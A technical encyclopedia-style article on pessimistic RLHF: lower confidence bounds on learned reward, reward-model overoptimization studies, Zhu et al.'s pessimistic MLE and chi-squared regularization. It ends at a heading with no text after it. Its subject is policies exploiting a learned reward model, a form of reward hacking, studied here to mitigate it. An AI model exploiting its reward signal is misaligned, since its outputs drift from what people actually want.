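# Pessimistic RLHF and the use of lower confidence bounds on learned reward

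## Why policies exploit a learned reward, and what a cautious estimate changes

Pessimistic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on human preferences. In ordinary RLHF, developers fit a reward model, which scores any possible response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The pessimistic variant lowers a response's score when the human data provide little information about it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) brought this idea into RLHF from research on learning from fixed datasets. Pessimism addresses a common failure of ordinary RLHF, in which a language model trained hard enough against a reward model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

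### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing an annotator a prompt with two responses and asking which is better, and fit the reward model to the answers. In the third step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model in this step is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the model as it was before this step. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and according to Lambert it mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

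The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses of equal reward split annotators evenly. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters $\theta$ under which the observed choices are most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE). In practice the computer minimizes

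$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{l})\big),$$

where $y_i^{w}$ is the response that the annotator preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{l}$ is the other one.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every response to another does not change the fit, so comparisons within a prompt cannot show whether its responses are all good or all bad. Modellers settle this by convention. Zhu and Jordan's team, for example, assume a reward linear in its parameters and require the parameters to sum to zero. A cautious score needs a margin of error, but one around a single response means little until the modeller has fixed a zero point, because the data determine only how certain the gap between responses is.

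There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually under a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

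Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses, which is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence from the reference policy is penalized. The policy that solves the problem multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and rescales, so at $\beta = 0.5$, if one response scores 1 point above another, its odds relative to the other rise about sevenfold. For best-of-n, researchers use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the divergence, which gives 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

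### The rise and fall of the gold score

Tracking how a policy exploits a learned reward requires measuring true quality throughout optimization, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model instead of human annotators. This *gold reward model* was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons, then optimized policies against them by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. Because the gold model could score any response without human labelling, they could plot learned reward and "true" reward side by side.

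The learned reward kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and fell, which is the pattern that the field calls overoptimization. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The $\beta$ here is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked that it held at $n = 60{,}000$.

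They also varied the model sizes, the amount of data and the KL penalty. Policies trained against larger reward models reached higher gold scores. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data brought higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. The design leaves out errors caused by the gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

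How far more data can help is clearer since Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data $M$ they recorded the best gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is very slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40 percent. (For their smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well.) In their theoretical model the gain over the reference policy can never exceed

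$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the spread of true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The ceiling applies to every way of using the data, pessimistic ones included. It does assume that the reward of one response carries no information about the reward of another, which is harsher than the situation of a real reward model. Still, caution cannot manufacture information. It can only bring the policy nearer to what the comparisons support.

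### Picking the top of a noisy list

Overoptimization arises partly from choosing the highest of many noisy scores, which can happen without a neural network. If 100 responses all have a true value of 0 and each is scored with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the top score will be about 2.5 on average, all of it noise. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions. Its smallest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives and an expected top estimate of 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the maximum introduces bias because an error that raises an option's score also makes that option more likely to be chosen. RLHF has plenty of such error, since agreement among human annotators is typically between 60 and 75 percent, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*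 (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

Noise with the same spread for every response explains why the true value falls short of the score, but not why it declines as selection increases. If the true values also vary with standard deviation 1, the best-scoring of 100 responses has an expected score of 3.5 and an expected true value of about 1.8, which is half the score but far above the average response. Gao and colleagues show that, for normally distributed quantities, true value rises with the score at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, where $X$ is the true value and $Z$ the noise. This rate is always positive, so more selection always helps a little. They attribute most of the observed fall to the policy drifting towards responses unlike those in the training data, where the score tracks quality less well. For example, if longer answers were always better in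 the comparisons, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

A small calculation reproduces the whole curve. Suppose that 1 response in 100 is of an odd kind that the comparisons rarely cover, with true value −1 and noise of standard deviation 5, while the rest are as before. Among 100 samples, an odd response scores highest only about one time in six, so selection usually helps. Among 10,000 samples, about 100 are odd, and the best of them scores around 11.5, compared with around 5.4 for the best ordinary response. Best-of-n then returns an odd response nearly every time, which is worse than a random draw. Subtracting three standard deviations of noise from every score lowers the odd responses by 15 points and the ordinary ones by 3, and an ordinary response then wins about 99 times in 100.

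The corrected score is a *lower confidence bound*, an estimate minus a margin for its uncertainty, so the true value is probably higher. The margin helps because it varies between responses; subtracting the same amount from all of them would not change their ranking. For example, the comparison data might cover one response well, giving an estimated reward of 0.8 ± 0.1, and cover another poorly, giving 1.2 ± 1.0. A *greedy* rule, which uses the estimates without subtracting the margins, picks the second response. Subtracting the margins gives lower bounds of 0.7 and 0.2, so the first response ranks higher.

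If the second candidate is the best-scoring of five unfamiliar responses, each with noise of standard deviation 1, its score of 1.2 is weak evidence that it is good. The top score would be about 1.2 on average even if all five had a true reward of zero, and a policy in training searches through far more than five. The greedy rule may be reasonable when these two candidates are considered alone, since 1.2 is the higher estimate.

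The margin also buys a guarantee. Suppose that every true reward $r(y)$ lies within a margin $b(y)$ of its estimate $\hat r(y)$, and let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest lower confidence bound. Then for any other response $y$,

$$r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - b(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - b(y) \;\ge\; r(y) - 2b(y).$$

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle one uses the fact that $\hat y$ has the highest bound. So the cautious choice falls short of any competitor by at most twice that competitor's margin. If one good response has a small margin, the cautious choice is also good, even if the margins of the other responses are large. For the greedy rule, the same argument gives a lower bound of $r(y) - b(y) - b(\hat y)$, where the last term is the margin of the chosen response and can be very large. The guarantee for the cautious choice therefore depends on how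 the margins are obtained. Zhu and colleagues derive them from the statistics of the comparisons, while Coste and colleagues use the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task.

### The origin in learning from fixed datasets

This reasoning took shape around 2020 in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn to act from a fixed record of past actions and rewards. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that separates the effects of underestimation and overestimation. The bound ensures a good decision if at least one good option is not seriously underestimated and no option is seriously overestimated. The second condition is very hard to meet when there are many options and limited data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for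 Offline RL?*, attributed the problem to a "spurious correlation" that arises because the same data determine both the errors and the choice, so the choice tends to favour overestimated options. They proved that a suitable penalty removes this part of the loss, both in single choices and in sequences of decisions.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021) describes a case in which one option always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Suppose the data contain 990 trials of the first option and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94 percent chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1, in which case the greedy rule, which picks the highest average observed reward, chooses it over the better option. Even a million more trials of the first option would not change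 this. The paper's algorithm subtracts a margin from each average, and the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. At a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the margin is 0.07 for the first option and 2.24 for each of the others. The lower bounds are therefore 0.43 for the first option and at most −1.24 for the others, so the algorithm picks the first.

Their guarantee requires *single-policy coverage*, which means the data must cover one good policy but need not cover every policy the learner might choose. In this simple setting, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $N$ is the number of trials and $1/C$ is the share of them that went to the best option.

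A learner that can gather more data should add the margin instead of subtracting it, as the standard exploration methods do. It will then try one of the ten doubtful options, see it fail a few times and lower the estimate. Further trials correct an overestimate in this way, whereas an underestimated option may never get another try. A learner with a fixed record can't run those trials, so its overestimates remain. Jin and colleagues' penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign flipped, but the symmetry is imperfect. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best option makes up more than half of the record, choosing the most frequent option can beat the lower confidence bound by a wide margin. They also show that no single setting of the penalty is best both there and on data where the best option is rarer.

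RLHF is offline as long as the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. It becomes partly online when developers collect new comparisons on the updated policy's responses and refit the reward model.

Even for fixed data, there is a serious objection to treating pessimism as the correct rule. In the example of the two candidates, the pessimistic rule guarantees at least 0.7 and the greedy rule only 0.2. But if loss is measured against the better candidate, the greedy rule has the smaller worst case. It loses at most 0.7, while the pessimistic rule can lose 1.5 (if the second candidate is really worth 2.2 and the first 0.7). *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result in this spirit. When the number of observations of each option is given, the greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all have the best possible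 worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. If the data cover only bad options, the optimistic rule does better because it tries an unseen one.

Pessimism does better than optimism when the well-covered options include a good one, which Xiao and colleagues argue is the more common case. They compared upper bounds on the loss of each rule when a random subset of $k$ options has unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. The pessimistic rule had the smaller bound with probability at least $1 - 1/k$. RLHF is probably more favorable to pessimism than this random setup, because annotators usually compare responses written by existing, reasonably competent models. The data therefore tend to cover decent answers and miss the strange ones that a policy reaches only under heavy optimization.

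## Pessimistic maximum likelihood for pairwise comparisons

Algorithms for fixed datasets of rewards can set an option's margin by counting how often the option appears in the dataset. Counting does not work for RLHF, because most of the responses a language model can write appear in no comparison. Zhu and colleagues instead derive the margin from the reward model's parameters. The comparisons determine some combinations of parameters precisely and others hardly at all, and a response's score is as uncertain as the combination it depends on.

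### The algorithm

The reward is assumed to be linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ numerical features describing the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. In practice, the features come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, so only a new last layer has to be fitted. The feature vectors have Euclidean norm at most $L$, and the true parameter vector $\theta^\star$ has norm at most $B$.

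Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparison $i$ depends on $\theta$ only through $\theta\cdot z_i$, where $z_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

describes which directions the $n$ comparisons explored. For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top\Sigma u$ is the average squared difference along $u$, and a value near zero means that the comparisons say almost nothing about that direction.

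The algorithm fits the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ and draws an ellipsoid around it:

$$\Theta = \big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)\le f^2\big\},\qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified, $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the ellipsoid finite in unexplored directions, and $\gamma$ reflects how much information a comparison provides in the least informative case. Zhu and colleagues prove that $\Theta$ contains $\theta^\star$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The ellipsoid is narrow in well-explored directions and long in the others.

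Each policy $\pi$ then receives the worst reward that any parameter vector in the ellipsoid would give it. With $\phi_\pi$ for the average features of the policy's responses, and $v$ for a reference vector explained below, this worst case has a closed form:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\theta\cdot(\phi_\pi - v) = \hat\theta\cdot(\phi_\pi-v) - f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

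The result, $\hat J$, is the estimate minus the product of the radius $f$ and a *coverage norm*, which is small when the comparison data cover the direction from $v$ to $\phi_\pi$ well. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons measure only differences. In the paper's example, a prompt has two responses, $a_0$ with features $(1,1)$ and $a_1$ with features $(1,0)$. The first feature cancels in every comparison between them, so $\Sigma$ has a zero in that position. With $v=0$, the coverage norm of $a_0$ is about $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, even if the data measure the gap between the two responses very well. Setting $v=\phi(a_1)$ removes the shared feature, so the norm is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

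The method also works when annotators rank $K$ responses at once. Developers can fit the whole ranking or split it into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, and Zhu and colleagues prove guarantees for both approaches. Fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently in large samples, and it gave smaller errors in their simulations with $K=4$ and $K=9$.

### Coverage and the guarantee

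Offline reinforcement learning usually measures coverage by a ratio. For a policy that gives one response $\pi(x)$ to each prompt, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the data. If it writes the chosen response one time in 100, the coefficient is 100. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, shows what pessimism changes. Leaving out logarithmic and problem-specific factors, the loss compared with a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

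$$\sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi'}C(\pi')}{n}}\ \text{ for the greedy rule},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)}{n}}\ \text{ for the pessimistic rule}.$$

The greedy bound needs all-policy coverage, meaning a small coefficient for every policy the learner might choose, while the pessimistic bound needs only single-policy coverage.

For whole responses these ratios are enormous. If the reference policy gives each of 100 words a probability of one half, the coefficient is $2^{100}$. The coverage norm avoids this problem because a comparison is informative about every response with similar features, including responses that nobody has compared. Zhu and colleagues' main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

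$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 2f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^\star}-v)\big\|,$$

where $J$ is the true average reward, $\pi^\star$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the algorithm returns. The proof applies the earlier argument for single responses to whole policies. It writes $J'(\pi)$ for $J(\pi)-\theta^\star\cdot v$ and splits the loss into three terms:

$$\big[J'(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J'(\hat\pi)\big].$$

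The middle term is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest $\hat J$. The last term is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains $\theta^\star$, since $\hat J$ is then a lower bound on the true value. The remaining term is the amount by which $\hat J$ underestimates the best policy. Its bound has a factor of 2 because both $\theta^\star$ and the worst parameter vector lie within the ellipsoid's radius of $\hat\theta$.

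A second theorem shows that, when $n$ is large enough, every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem whose coverage norm is at most $\Lambda$. The proof uses $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. At every prompt, one response is either slightly better or slightly worse than another, and the data include too few comparisons of it to tell which. This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on $n$, $d$ and $\Lambda$, but the upper bound has an extra factor of $1/\gamma$.

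### A case where the greedy rule never recovers

Zhu and colleagues prove that greedy maximum likelihood can fail, using an example with one prompt and four responses. The true parameters are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one of $a_2$ with $a_3$. The best response, $a_4$, is never compared, but the feature difference between $a_4$ and $a_3$ is the same as between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the data still give a good estimate of how much better $a_4$ is than $a_3$.

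The worse of $a_2$ and $a_3$ wins their only comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, no other comparison contradicts the result, so the fit raises the first parameter as far as the limit $B=2$ allows. The table shows the result for $n=10{,}000$, with $v=0$ and an illustrative radius of $3/\sqrt n = 0.03$.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
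| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The greedy rule picks $a_1$ and loses 1.0, while the pessimistic rule picks $a_4$. If the estimated order of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is reversed, the greedy rule picks $a_2$, which is no better. More data of the same kind leave the greedy rule's average loss near 0.27, because the poorly covered direction gets one comparison however large $n$ grows. The margin of $a_1$ does not shrink either, because the radius falls as $1/\sqrt n$ but the coverage norm rises as $\sqrt n$.

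The paper simulated this problem with $n$ from 10 to 500, repeating each size 100 times. The error of the maximum-likelihood estimate shrank in the norm defined by $\Sigma$, but the greedy policy did not become good. Both can happen because that norm gives the neglected direction a weight of only $1/n$. For example, at $n=10{,}000$, an error of 2.36 in the first parameter counts as 0.024. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

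This success depends on the reference vector. Setting $v=0$ is equivalent to using the features of $a_3$, so the calculation treats the reward of $a_3$ as known. The comparisons are symmetrical. They show that $a_1$ beats $a_2$ by about 0.1 and that $a_4$ beats $a_3$ by the same amount, and only one comparison connects the two pairs. If $v$ is the feature vector of $a_2$ instead, $a_3$ and $a_4$ get the margins of 3, and the pessimistic rule picks $a_1$ whichever way the single comparison goes. It then does worse than the greedy rule, which errs only 27 percent of the time. The paper's own rule of thumb leads to this choice of $v$, because $a_2$ is the most frequent response in the data.

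The theorem still holds with that $v$, but its bound no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. Single-policy coverage in RLHF therefore means that the data cover the difference between a good policy and a baseline. Developers need a reason other than the comparisons to trust the baseline.

When developers can collect more data, there is an easier solution. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same norm can be used to find the pair of responses whose comparison would be most informative. In this example, that pair is $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the majority result of 25 more comparisons between them would be correct about 99 times in 100.

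### How wide the proven margin is

The radius of $3/\sqrt n$ was only an illustration, and the radius in the theorem is far larger. The reason is $\gamma$. A comparison between responses whose rewards differ by $t$ contributes information in proportion to $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, which is 0.25 for equal responses and 0.018 at a gap of 4, where the winner is nearly certain. The proof assumes the smallest value that the limits on features and parameters permit:

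$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

(The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof requires $2LB$.) The radius therefore grows exponentially with the permitted range of rewards. In the four-response example, $L=\sqrt2$ and $B=2$, so $\gamma$ is about 1/288. With $\delta=0.05$ and the unspecified constant $C$ set to 1, a margin of 0.1 on $a_4$ requires about 50 million comparisons. With fewer, the rule would typically choose $a_3$. The reward would be only 0.1 lower, but a few thousand comparisons are enough to establish that difference.

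Much of this excess comes from the proof technique. In the example, the compared features differ by vectors of length 1, so no permitted parameters produce a gap above 2. Using 2 in place of $2LB$ reduces the requirement to about 54,000. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) likewise traces the exponential factor to using one worst-case value for all comparisons, and cites work going back to 2020 that uses each observation's own value instead. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves a bound in which the worst-case value affects only a lower-order term. These results concern learners that choose their own comparisons, so they only partly address the case of a fixed dataset.

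The assumption of a linear reward on fixed features is harder to remove. Developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the last layer. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term that depends on the reward function's curvature and does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. The matrix in that bound also uses gradients at the true parameters, which are unknown. They leave finding a bound that vanishes with more data as an open problem and suggest heuristic substitutes for neural networks, including the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, which they regard as a form of pessimism.

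### Margins from large-sample statistics

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, avoid the worst-case radius by using standard errors. Their model also allows annotators to differ in reliability. It multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor that depends on the annotator's background, and this factor can be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse answer. As the number of comparisons grows, the estimated reward of a response becomes normally distributed around the true one, which gives the lower bound

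$$r_{\hat\theta}(x,y) - q\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,y)^\top S\,\phi(x,y)}{n}}.$$

$S$ is estimated from the data, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. In simulations with three features, these intervals contained the true reward 92 to 94 percent of the time at $n=200$ and about 95 percent at $n=600$. For $a_4$ in the example above, this margin shrinks to 0.1 after about 1,500 comparisons instead of 50 million.

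These intervals are realistic where data are plentiful, but the theory behind them excludes the failure case because it assumes that each direction's share of the comparisons stays above a fixed positive level as $n$ grows. The neglected direction in the example gets a share of only $1/n$. Under that assumption the greedy rule's loss also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove for their pessimistic rule does not show that pessimism does better.

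An interval for one response is also much narrower than the ellipsoid their proof requires, which must cover all parameters at once. With the 2,048 features in their language-model experiment, a 95 percent ellipsoid has a radius of about 46 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single response.

For that experiment, Liu and colleagues fitted a reward model to 80 percent of 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators. They then generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and selected among them by best-of-$n$, using either the estimated reward or its lower bound. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold standard. The lower bound gave higher gold scores at all five values of $n$, by 0.7 to 2.2 percent, though the paper reports no standard errors. It did not prevent overoptimization, since under both rules the gold score peaked at $n = 40$ and had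 fallen by about 50 points, a sixth of its value, at $n = 128$.

### Whether pessimism is the best rule

The failure case seems to conflict with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that greedy and optimistic rules also come close to the best possible worst-case loss. They study rules that pick the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average observed reward of option $i$ and $n_i$ its number of observations. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. Up to a logarithmic factor, the best possible worst-case loss for fixed counts is of order $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, so the least-observed option sets the rate. If it has one observation, the worst-case loss stays large no matter how much data the other options have.

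The two results consider different sets of problems in the worst case. Reversing the sign of the first parameter in the four-response example makes the true rewards 1.1, 1.0, 0 and 0.1. The single comparison now favors the better pair 73 percent of the time, so the greedy rule usually picks $a_1$, the best response. The pessimistic rule with $v=0$ still always picks $a_4$, whose reward is 1.0 below the best. Xiao and colleagues' worst case includes both kinds of problem, which cannot be reliably distinguished from the data. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is useful only where the coverage norm of the best policy is small. In the reversed problem that norm is about 100 at $n=10{,}000$, so the guarantee is not useful there.

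Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can meet a stricter standard, that of coming within a constant factor of the best reasonable rule on every individual problem. They then proposed dividing a rule's loss by the error in estimating the best option's value when the best option is known. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of observations. For the greedy and optimistic rules, it can grow faster than that without limit.

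This criterion counts heavily against the greedy rule in the original example, because the rule's average loss stays at 0.27 while the data determine the value of $a_4$ ever more precisely. In the reversed example, the value of $a_1$ is very uncertain, so the pessimistic rule's loss of 1.0 counts as acceptable. Large losses are therefore acceptable under the criterion in the problems where pessimism incurs them. The criterion precisely describes what pessimism achieves, which is how Xiao and colleagues present it, but someone who cares equally about both kinds of problem gets little reason from it to adopt pessimism.

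The argument for lower confidence bounds is stronger if one assumes coverage. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case only over problems with a given coverage coefficient $C$ for the best policy. With a single context and $C\ge2$, no rule can improve on the $\sqrt{C/N}$ rate of lower confidence bounds, even when $C$ is known. There is an exception when the best option makes up most of the data, but it disappears with two or more contexts (prompts, in RLHF). Their proofs assume that the learner observes rewards directly, so they do not address the choice of baseline that comparisons require.

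## Pessimism through distance from the reference policy

Confidence ellipsoids are impractical for a large neural network. The KL penalty takes much less computation because it needs only the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give to a response. Zhu and colleagues regard it as a heuristic form of pessimism, since the comparisons tend to cover responses far from the reference policy poorly. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL penalty is too weak to provide this pessimism and propose a stronger penalty that is just as easy to compute.

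### How much each penalty lets a response grow

Suppose that learned rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The exponential weights $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ of the best policy under a KL penalty can then make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. Huang and colleagues penalize the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

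The best policy under the χ² penalty multiplies each reference probability by $\max\{0,\,1+(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The largest possible factor is $1+R/\beta$. At $R/\beta=10$, this is 11, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty. If the reference policy produces some response one time in 10,000, and the reward model overrates it by $10\beta$ relative to all others, the KL policy produces it 69 percent of the time and the χ² policy 0.1 percent.

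Raising $\beta$ until $R/\beta=2.4$ would also hold the KL policy to a factor of 11, but between two equally common responses whose rewards differ by $R/2$, that policy would pick the better one only 77 percent of the time. The χ² policy at $R/\beta=10$ always picks it. The χ² penalty limits how much the policy can favor rare responses while leaving it more freedom among common ones, which suits data that cover the common ones well.

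The proof that a KL penalty is too weak uses an example with four possible responses. The reference policy produces a safe response, with reward 1/2, half the time. Two rare responses, with rewards 1 and 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The fourth response has reward 0 and makes up the remaining probability. For large $n$, there is a 13 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, leaving no evidence of which one is good. If the reward model then swaps their rewards, at $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$ the KL policy produces the worthless rare response 96 percent of the time. With a penalty that adds the χ² and KL divergences, the policy produces the safe response 99 percent of the time.

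With this prompt alone, the KL policy does well at a larger $\beta$, writing the safe response 94 percent of the time at $\beta=0.15$. The full construction therefore adds a second prompt, where the best response leads by a margin of order $1/\log n$, too small for a policy with a large $\beta$ to exploit. No single $\beta$ works well for both prompts, and the loss is at least of order $1/\log n$. Halving a loss of this order requires squaring the number of comparisons, whereas halving a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$ requires only four times as many. However, the proven lower bound on the loss is small, at 0.006 for $n=1{,}000$.

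### Why the χ² divergence measures uncertainty

A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses. Let $e(y)$ be its error on the reward gap between a response $y$ and a typical reference response, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. For any other policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right]\le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)},\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

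Here $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient from the previous section, extended to policies that choose among several responses at random. The χ² divergence thus limits how much the error can grow when the policy changes. A small KL divergence does not guarantee that the error grows only slightly. A policy that puts 10 percent of its probability on a one-in-a-million response has a KL divergence of only 1.06, but its $C(\pi)$ is 10,000, so the average error can be 100 times as large as under the reference policy.

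Subtracting $\beta C(\pi)$ from the estimated reward therefore acts much like using a lower confidence bound. The overestimate is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$, so after the penalty is subtracted it is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ for any policy that training finds. The penalty and the estimation error together lower the score of a good policy $\pi^\star$ by at most $\beta C(\pi^\star)+\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}$. With the best choice of $\beta$, the total loss relative to $\pi^\star$ is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}$, which depends on the coverage of $\pi^\star$ but not of any other policy.

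### From DPO to χPO

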